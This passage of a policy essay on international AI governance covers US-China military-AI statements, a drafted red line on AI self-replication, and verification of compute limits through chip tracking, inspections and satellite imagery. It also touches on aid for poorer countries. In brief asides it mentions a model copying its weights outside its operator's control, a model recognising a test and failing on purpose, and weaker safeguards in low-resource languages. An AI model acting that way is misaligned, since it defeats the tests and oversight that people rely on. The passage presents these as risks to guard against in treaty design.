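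The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries can still let AI analyse satellite data, identify an apparent attack and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would still have the final say, but might perhaps be able to do little more than accept or reject the AI's assessment. The red-lines campaign gives a ban on letting AI take launch decisions or other "critical command-and-control decisions" as one of its examples. It says the two countries have already agreed to this ban, but they agreed only to the part about launch decisions.

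Trump and Xi put less in writing about military AI than their officials later said. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the September summit in Washington. It includes the AI dialogue and the channel for incidents, but no limit on what either military may do with AI.

In a television interview after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent described such a limit in three inconsistent ways. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the last would allow a general to order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets.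 Every version requires a human to be "involved", which could mean studying each target or approving a list of hundreds in a few minutes.

China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries "should" work together to keep AI under human control, but it does not report that Trump agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

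The remark may still have some value. Officers on both sides have heard that their leaders object to fully autonomous attacks, and diplomats can cite it when they ask for further commitments. But neither government could accuse the other of breaking it, because they have published no common text. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where publishing even one agreed sentence would be an improvement.

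### Rewriting a red line

One of the campaign's example red lines would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Most people understand what this is meant to prevent, but if a treaty included it, an inspector would have trouble applying almost every part of it to a company.

| Words | The inspector's difficulty | Replacement |
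|---|---|---|
| "capable of" | A model that has never copied itself might still be able to | A result in a published test |
| "replicating" | Companies copy models onto new servers every day | Copying its own weights to a computer outside the operator's control and starting the copy |
| "significantly improving themselves" | Developers routinely use AI to write the code for its successors | None; this needs a separate rule |
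| "explicit human authorization" | A director could approve everything once a year | A named manager's written approval of one particular run, in advance |

With these changes, the red line might read as follows. The numbers are only examples.

1. Before a frontier model first gets access to an outside network, its developer must have it attempt to copy itself 100 times in a sealed test environment. Each attempt includes obtaining the weights, getting into another computer and starting the copy.
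2. If the model succeeds even once, nobody may run it outside the sealed environment until the developer has added safeguards and it has failed all 100 attempts in a new test.
3. Nobody may give a frontier model access to both its own weights and an outside network unless a named manager has approved that run in writing beforehand.
4. The developer must record every transfer of the weights and keep the records for two years.

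An inspector could apply this by repeating the test, reading the approvals and comparing the records with network traffic. But a model could fail all 100 attempts and still be unsafe. If it succeeded 3% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 attempts. No number of attempts would help if the model recognised the test and failed on purpose.

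The precise version also reveals a dispute over open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model and connects it to the internet has given it access to its own weights and an outside network. Under the third clause, every user who did this with a frontier model would need a manager's written approval, which in practice would end the open release of frontier models. China, whose developers lead in open-weight models, would probably refuse. Chinese and American negotiators could both accept the campaign's original sentence and not notice this problem until the first inspection.

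A precise rule is also easier to evade. A developer could keep an agent away from its own weights but let it train a near-identical model elsewhere, which would break none of the four clauses. If negotiators kept the broad prohibition in the treaty and put the tests in an annex, a company that found a way around the tests would still break the treaty.

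## How could governments check that others keep to the rules?

In the two-state game, a state that would prefer to be careful still races unless it trusts its rival to be careful too. Reliable checks could provide that trust. In an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on.

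Checks can be imperfect as long as they expose cheating before the cheat gains a decisive lead. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, considers a deal in which the United States and China declare very large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Both countries might want this if neither expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance. If it could, a single undetected run might secure that dominance, and hardly any system of checks would be reliable enough.

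Most proposals start with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier AI depends on it. Compute comes from physical chips, which few companies can make. Belfield notes that each controlled type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe three jobs: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training comes to need less compute.

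### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose a treaty forbids undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A forbidden run of that length would therefore need about 32,000 chips.

The table below assumes that better methods cut the computing needed for the same capability to a third every year. Its power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and its last column uses their findings on satellite images.

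| Time | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Could a satellite image reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 11 MW | Only just |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | Probably not |
| After 4 years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.4 MW | No |

After two years, a developer could match the models the treaty was meant to control with a ninth of the permitted computing, and would not have to declare the run. To keep covering models that capable, negotiators would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level, which would bring many more companies under the treaty. A developer could also try to evade the limit by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so the limit has to apply to the whole run, however long it lasts.

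Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the assumed pace of improvement, better methods would take about six years to make up that thousandfold difference. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a new model matches older ones on a broad set of tests with less computing. But the panel can respond only to methods it knows about, and companies have good reason to keep their best ones secret.

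A limit on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it software tools, training it further on a narrow task, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a separate, lower limit for further training, but none of the other seven proposals gives a figure for it.

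Openly released weights are even harder to control. Anyone can copy them, and a single server may be enough to run the model, so a registry of large clusters would not include most of its users. Nobody can recall the copies if testers later find a dangerous ability. Any check on an open-weight model must therefore happen before release.

### Following the chips

Sales records can show who owns most of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest but might still miss around a million chips. That would be enough for about 30 runs of the size in the example.

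In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They consider paperwork alone weak, because smugglers can forge it and chips often pass through several distributors and resellers. They rate two newer methods highly.

One method checks roughly where an advanced chip is. Each chip holds a secret key that it uses to prove its identity. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rough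 prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

A slow reply proves little because it could come from a distant chip or a busy network. A working system has to allow for ordinary delays, so a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. The method also can't locate chips that are still in a crate.

Random return requests need no new technology. An inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 5% of a buyer's chips were missing, 60 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Export officials have not yet used this method.

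The United States may soon test location checks on a large scale. The Chip Security Act would make them compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad, and one version passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Negotiators may include it in this year's defence bill. The industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the account depends on Foster's word.

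### Looking from outside

Governments can use satellite images to look for large data centres in another country without its permission. Ten thousand H100 chips give off about 10 MW of heat, and the cooling towers that remove it look out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites are harder to spot because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

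Electricity records may help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and inspectors need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

Satellite searches are available now, but the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty. Satellite images also do not show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

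### Going inside

On-site inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and question staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such visits as feasible today. Stricter audits would use surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destructive tests on sample chips to detect active deception, but research cited in the paper describes this kind of auditing as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

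Inspections have to account for deception. In a current criminal case, American prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels, while one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against replicas by switching machines on and having the chips prove their identity. Unannounced inspections also help. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Video inspections cost less than visits, but the inspector has to rule out faked footage, for example by asking staff to hold up a code.

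Counting chips does not show what they compute. To let inspectors check, an operator could keep records of the calculations its chips perform. Inspectors could then choose parts of the record at random, repeat those calculations on machines they trust and compare the results. For a training run, the developer would save the model's weights at intervals and hand over a digital fingerprint of each version. Inspectors would then repeat the training between two of the saved versions. Large mismatches would suggest a false record, though small ones can occur because chips round numbers differently.

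This method could expose a developer that trains a bigger model than it declared, but it cannot reveal work on undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore says its effectiveness depends on the share of the world's chips it covers. The paper also considers using software to scan all users' questions to AI models, and the models' answers, for forbidden research. That would catch some violations that chip counts miss, but it would be an enormous invasion of privacy.

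Independent tests measure what a model can do, so they stay useful when training needs less computing power. Government institutes already run them, but a company could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Testers therefore need proof that the model on a company's servers is the one they examined, and engineers are still developing ways to provide that proof.

Insiders may know about a secret training run that no instrument would detect. Five of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would protect whistleblowers. Nuclear history suggests that informants matter. In 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Some countries already protect employees who report dangers, but a government that runs a secret project can imprison anyone who talks. A treaty could give staff a confidential way to contact an international body, and willing member countries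 could offer them refuge. Inspectors should treat a tip as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, because rivals and angry employees can invent one.

Several weak methods can form a strong system if they fail for different reasons. For example, if three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 78%.

### Nuclear, chemical and aviation precedents

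Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the uranium and plutonium that a country declares with what they measure. They also use seals, cameras and swabs that pick up microscopic traces. In the 1980s they concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency has since looked at each country's nuclear activities as a whole, using a wider range of information. AI inspectors who visited only registered data centres would risk missing secret ones in the same way.

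Software is much harder to account for than uranium because it can be duplicated. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The IAEA also works mostly in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would have to start with the two strongest AI powers.

Arms control between Washington and Moscow is closer to that situation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, if governments prepare, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips are no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system they could extend quickly when politics allowed. The paper's case is strongest for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. It would be weaker after four years in the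 example above, because 400 chips would then be enough.

Chemical weapons inspectors have more experience with private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, they visit factories that make ordinary products, and the owners may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Syria joined in 2013, gave an incomplete account of its chemical weapons and kept using them. Laboratories can check samples against a list of banned substances, but no chemical signature distinguishes a dangerous AI model from a harmless one.

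Aviation has a lighter kind of inspection. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether governments supervise their airlines properly. It cannot fine anyone, but other countries act on its findings. After ICAO reported serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand then had to recertify its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

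An AI body could likewise audit national regulators without seeing any company's weights. Penalties for failing an audit would be harder to enforce, though, because officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, while people can download a model from almost anywhere. Companies can also update a model every week, whereas aircraft designs change slowly. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies that includes ICAO and the IAEA, suggests asking which functions AI needs instead of which institution to copy. That approach is sensible, although Microsoft would be one of the companies inspected.

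### Secrecy and cost

Governments that suspect inspectors of spying may distrust tracking equipment too. Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia says that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, and that its monitoring software is optional. China may see a location check that reassures the United States as a threat, so engineers from both countries would have to be able to examine its design.

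Inspectors can check compliance without seeing confidential records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, proposes simple checking devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Confidential records would go to the shared centre, which could repeat the calculations and release only whether the rules were followed. Mobile devices such as weapons would be harder to check, according to the report. A software update could remove the human approval step from a drone without changing its appearance, so the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November would be among the hardest promises to check.

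Money is a smaller obstacle. If five inspectors spent a week at each of 1,000 large data centres twice a year, the work would take 10,000 person-weeks, or about 220 full-time inspectors. Permanent inspectors at every site would cost far more, and finding enough qualified people could be difficult. The US export-control agency already lacks the resources to enforce its rules. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would close the gap, and recommend accredited private auditors. But auditors will have a reason to be lenient if the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

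### What happens to a cheat

Belfield proposes linking inspection to the supply of chips. An International AI Agency would certify that countries regulate frontier AI properly, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The scheme would begin with a registry and a unique number for each chip, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips themselves.

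The threat of losing access to chips would be serious for most countries, because they import them. It would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them. China already faces American export controls, so it has less to lose from a further ban. Access to chips in return for inspections might appeal to China, but the United States would have to give up part of the lead its controls are meant to protect. Some researchers whose work Hatz reviews also warn that a club of chip-owning countries would widen the gap between rich and poor.

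Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building enforcement into the hardware. A chip would need a valid licence to keep working, and a regulator could refuse to renew it. This would be much faster than going to court, but it would also let whoever controls the licences shut chips down remotely, a capability China accused Nvidia of installing.

Governments could instead close their markets to a company that breaks the rules, as the aviation example suggests. This would matter to a company with foreign customers but would hardly affect a secret military laboratory. Wider sanctions have a mixed record. North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves.

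The most drastic idea in Hatz's review is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. It requires no treaty or inspectorate, but a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance could start a war. A treaty could lower that risk by requiring governments to seek an explanation and a short-notice inspection before any penalty.

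### From laboratory trials to a joint test

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which repeats recorded calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and uses devices that copy the data passing through network cables. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. This kind of trial is more informative because the checks need to work even when operators are dishonest.

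Both projects use racks of servers, whereas a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could catch a determined cheat at that scale, or prove to a rival government, without revealing secrets, that a cluster is doing no forbidden training. There is also no proven way to find small hidden sites. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from China, the United States and Britain, says the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing with industry and public authorities.

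The two governments could begin testing ways to check each other before they agree on any limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its test sites and measure a blast. They then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. For AI, each side could try to cheat on a small computing cluster running a model with no secrets in it, while the other side's engineers tried to detect the cheating.

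## How could the benefits of AI reach countries that do not build it?

Under a system of rules and inspections, some 190 governments would be asked to help control a technology that most of them buy from abroad, and many will want to know what they get in return. At Davos, Tharman named securing AI's gains as one of the two purposes of governance. A country without a frontier developer may support the rules and inspections only if it expects a share of those gains.

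### Gains that researchers have measured

The clearest gains come from software made for a single task. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This has saved thousands of people's sight, but only because nearby clinics were ready to treat the patients whom the software flagged.

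General-purpose models have also helped clinicians. In 2025 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that warns staff of possible mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But any difference in patients' recovery rates was too small to rule out chance. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the model behind the assistant.

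In education, the benefits of AI depend heavily on how the product is designed. The Panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, and students whose tutor program gave hints instead of answers did 127% better. When researchers tested them later, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, while the hints had prevented much of the damage. A ministry judging such products would therefore need to look at later test results as well as practice scores.

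Evidence from farming is harder to interpret. In 12 countries, early-warning systems that combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions have prompted aid agencies to send cash or food before a crisis fully developed. Families ate better and were less likely to sell belongings in desperation. The aid itself probably explains much of the improvement, and AI helped it arrive sooner.

Forecasts for whole economies are much less certain. The Panel cites cautious estimates that AI will raise productivity by a total of less than 1% over ten years, and others that GDP will end up 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. Most of the research behind such figures comes from rich countries. The IMF finds that emerging economies have fewer jobs exposed to AI and are less ready to use it, so they may see less disruption but also smaller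 gains. Weak effects today do not rule out large ones later. Factories had electricity for decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

### The access gap

The gap between poorer and rich countries is smaller in using AI than in building it. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) gives the latest figures on use, from a brief the UN Scientific Panel published in November. The table also draws on the Panel's July report and on a count by MacroPolo, an American think tank, of where leading AI researchers worked in 2022.

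| Measure | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | United States 59, China 35 | 13 |
| Leading AI researchers, by place of work, 2022 | United States 42%, China 28% | 30% |
| Working-age people using generative AI, April to June 2026 | Global North 28.8% | Global South 16.2% |

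People in the Global North are less than twice as likely to use generative AI as people in the Global South, but the United States has more than seven times as much computing power as all other countries except China combined. Chatbots spread quickly because anyone with a phone and a connection can try one, but about two billion people, or 24% of the world's population, are still offline.

Many people who are online get a worse product. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Panel estimates that over 1,000 of them have the social, digital and data foundations that AI developers need, but developers serve only a fraction of these well. Boechat notes that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to the *Thematic Brief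 on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN). Safeguards designed around American habits may also fail elsewhere, for example when a fraudster in East Africa uses a local language and a mobile money service that the developer never tested.

### Computing power, data and models

A country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, according to the Panel's November brief, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Adapting is much cheaper than building but still requires some computing power.

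India is trying to provide computing power as a public service. It aims to make more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, available as shared infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The government subsidises the price, and in 2025 researchers and start-ups could rent a GPU for about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. Indian officials have also proposed a platform called Maitri for sharing AI resources with other countries.

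Smaller countries could pool their chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional GPU pools funded jointly by governments, businesses and philanthropies. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a pool of 1,000 chips would cost $30 million before buildings, electricity and staff, and would supply about 8.8 million chip-hours a year. Adapting a small model on eight chips for three days takes 576 chip-hours, so the pool could in principle serve about 15,000 such projects a year. It could not train a frontier model, since even the run in the earlier example needed 32,000 chips.

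Having chips within its borders also does not make a country independent. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a domestic data centre may still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, and OpenAI's models. But dependence comes in degrees. A university that runs an open-weight model on imported chips can keep using it for years after its supplier stops selling to it, while one that rents a closed model over the internet may lose access overnight.

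Data may be a better investment than chips. According to the Panel's brief, data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. A well-made collection of spoken Kinyarwanda can help train every later model, while chips need replacing after a few years. Local adaptation can also improve results. The Panel reports that a health assistant in one national health app assessed new patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product, so it made about half as many mistakes.

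Good data depends on people who speak the language and know the subject, and they should have a say in how others use their work. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* notes that the Global South has 88% of the world's population and generates vast amounts of data, but that companies process much of it abroad. A community that gives its recordings away without conditions may later have to pay for a product that a foreign company trained on them.

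### Skills, standards and trade rules

Training costs less than a data centre, but its results are harder to measure. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that officials at the New Delhi summit discussed a UN-supported network of training centres that Saudi Arabia and Kenya initiated. India plans to teach AI in all university courses, and Morocco wants to train and certify 200,000 people by 2030. But a certificate does not show that its holder can run a hospital system safely. The best graduates may also leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and richer countries would then benefit from training that a poor country paid for.

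Governments need their own skilled staff, if only to avoid buying bad products. Even rich countries fall short. Among OECD members, 83% have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before an agency starts using a system. A ministry could begin with a small team that writes contracts, tests products in local languages and can stop a system that fails.

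Common technical standards make such tests cheaper. Singapore is working with ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, on a common way to test generative AI, as its digital minister told the Geneva meeting in July (Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). A Ghanaian company that had to pass a $50,000 safety test in each of 20 countries would pay $1 million. If the other 19 countries accepted the first result, it would pay only $50,000. Global standards can cause problems if the people who write them test only in English. Poorer countries therefore need to help write them, and they start far behind. Guterres says that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

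The *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for "interoperability, not uniformity". Each country would keep its own rules but design them to work with those of others. This lets countries account for local conditions, but every extra national requirement makes companies less likely to serve a small market.

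Trade rules determine whether a company can sell AI services abroad. If every country insisted that data stay on local servers, a start-up in Manila would need a data centre in each country where it had customers. The 11 members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have a digital economy agreement to develop common rules for data flows. But many digital trade deals also forbid governments to demand a company's source code as a condition of sale. This protects companies from theft, but without an exception for regulators it could prevent a health ministry from examining the AI it buys. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has such an exception.

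### Who would pay

Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). Nine months later, a UN report from the Barbados summit, carried by allAfrica, still described the fund as a proposal and mentioned no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

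The fund's $3 billion is less than two days of investment by the five American companies that spend most on data centres, which were investing at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026. But the fund does not have to compete with them. Divided equally among the 118 countries that belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024, it would give each about $25 million. That is less than the price of the chips in the regional pool above, but it would pay for a good testing team and several language collections.

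The UN has also considered less conventional ways to raise money. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists bonds that donors would repay later, debt relief for governments that spend the savings on AI capacity, and grants that pay out only when a project reaches agreed results. Bonds would make money available sooner but would not increase the total unless donors pledged more. Debt relief would help governments with large debts, but lenders would have to agree to it.

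The New Delhi summit encouraged wider access to AI but committed no fixed sums. Its declaration came with a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources, and a shared collection of successful projects for other countries to copy. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits India with drawing attention to the need for fairer access. But in its July statement, the South Centre called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", which the summit's voluntary promises do not provide.

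Two health funds deliver such outcomes. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, collects money from donors and makes grants to countries that apply with a plan. Independent experts review the plans, and donor and recipient groups have equal votes on the board. The fund's *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) says the partnership has helped save 72 million lives. This is an estimate of how many more people would have died otherwise, and governments and other donors also contributed to the result.

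Gavi, founded in 2000, buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. Manufacturers accept lower prices in return for large, predictable orders. Countries pay a growing share as their incomes rise, and some, such as Indonesia, have gone from receiving money to giving it.

An AI fund could also buy in bulk, negotiating one price for computing time or a proven diagnostic tool on behalf of 50 countries that would each get worse terms alone. Its results would be harder to measure than those of a vaccine fund. A vaccine works in much the same way everywhere and officials can count the children who receive it, while an AI tool may work well in one hospital and fail in the next. If the fund paid for each person trained, training providers would run many short courses to raise the count.

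Both health funds also show how much pooled finance depends on donors. In 2025 the Global Fund raised about $11 billion of the $18 billion it wanted, and Gavi raised just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted after the United States said it would stop contributing. According to Ibrahim's *The Global Fund at a Crossroads*, the Global Fund's money is substantial but too little to maintain its current approach. *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the fund still helped put over a million more people on HIV treatment. An AI fund would ask the same governments for money at a bad time, and it could not point to lives saved.

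### What Washington and Beijing offer

The United States and China already supply AI to poorer countries, mostly on commercial or strategic terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government supports the sales with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. One stated purpose is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In February 2026 the administration announced a Tech Corps, part of the Peace Corps, which will send volunteers abroad to help people use American AI.

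China works partly through WAICO, but its companies' open-weight models may matter more, because anyone can use them without joining an organization. China also sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024.

Competition between the two should lower prices and improve terms for buyers. But a government that buys a complete package may find it expensive to switch later, since it will have trained its staff and set up its data and software around one supplier's products. Neither programme was designed mainly to make AI safe, and a supplier that fears losing a sale has a reason to ask few questions about safeguards.

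### Safeguards in return for access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined the two aims of governance in one bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In an AI version, states would secure the models and chips on their territory, report incidents and regulate large training runs in exchange for computing power, models and training.

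Most countries have less to offer in a bargain over AI than they had in 1968, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. In 1963, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, so their promises not to build them were valuable. Few countries other than the United States and China could train a frontier model soon, so a promise by Senegal not to train one would be worth little to the US government.

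Poorer countries can instead offer not to host secret training runs, to stop smugglers from moving chips through their ports, and to report incidents that nobody else has seen. These promises will become more valuable as training needs fewer chips. In the earlier example, 400 chips were enough after four years, and many countries could afford that.

In November 2025 the United States allowed one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Both countries are rich, have plenty of energy and are important to American foreign policy. A treaty would have to offer similar terms to countries with none of these advantages.

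The value of the bargain also depends on whether the supplier can take the benefit back.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can they withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model, used over the internet | The company and its government | Yes, within minutes |
| Advanced chips | Mostly American designers and the US government | Future deliveries, yes; installed chips, only with remote controls |
| Money | Donors | Yes, at the next budget |
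| Skills | The people who have learned them | No, though they may emigrate |
| Open weights | Whoever has a copy | No |

A foreign company can withdraw a service that users in another country depend on. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara had broken no Indian law, but it lost access to its own email and data until it went to court and Microsoft restored the service. A hospital or power company that relied on a foreign AI model could suffer much more.

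Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that a government must be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. She also thinks an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in Barbados. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making companies accept a set of AI security principles before they can enter a market. That would give importing countries some bargaining power, but a market as small as Barbados has little unless it acts with others.

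A benefit that nobody can withdraw is safest for the country that receives it, but it gives that country no further reason to keep its promises. A reasonable agreement would therefore make training, data and harmless models permanent, while access to the newest chips and the most powerful models would depend on continued compliance. Suppliers could cut off that access only after a warning and an independent ruling, and would have to keep hospitals and other essential services running in the meantime.

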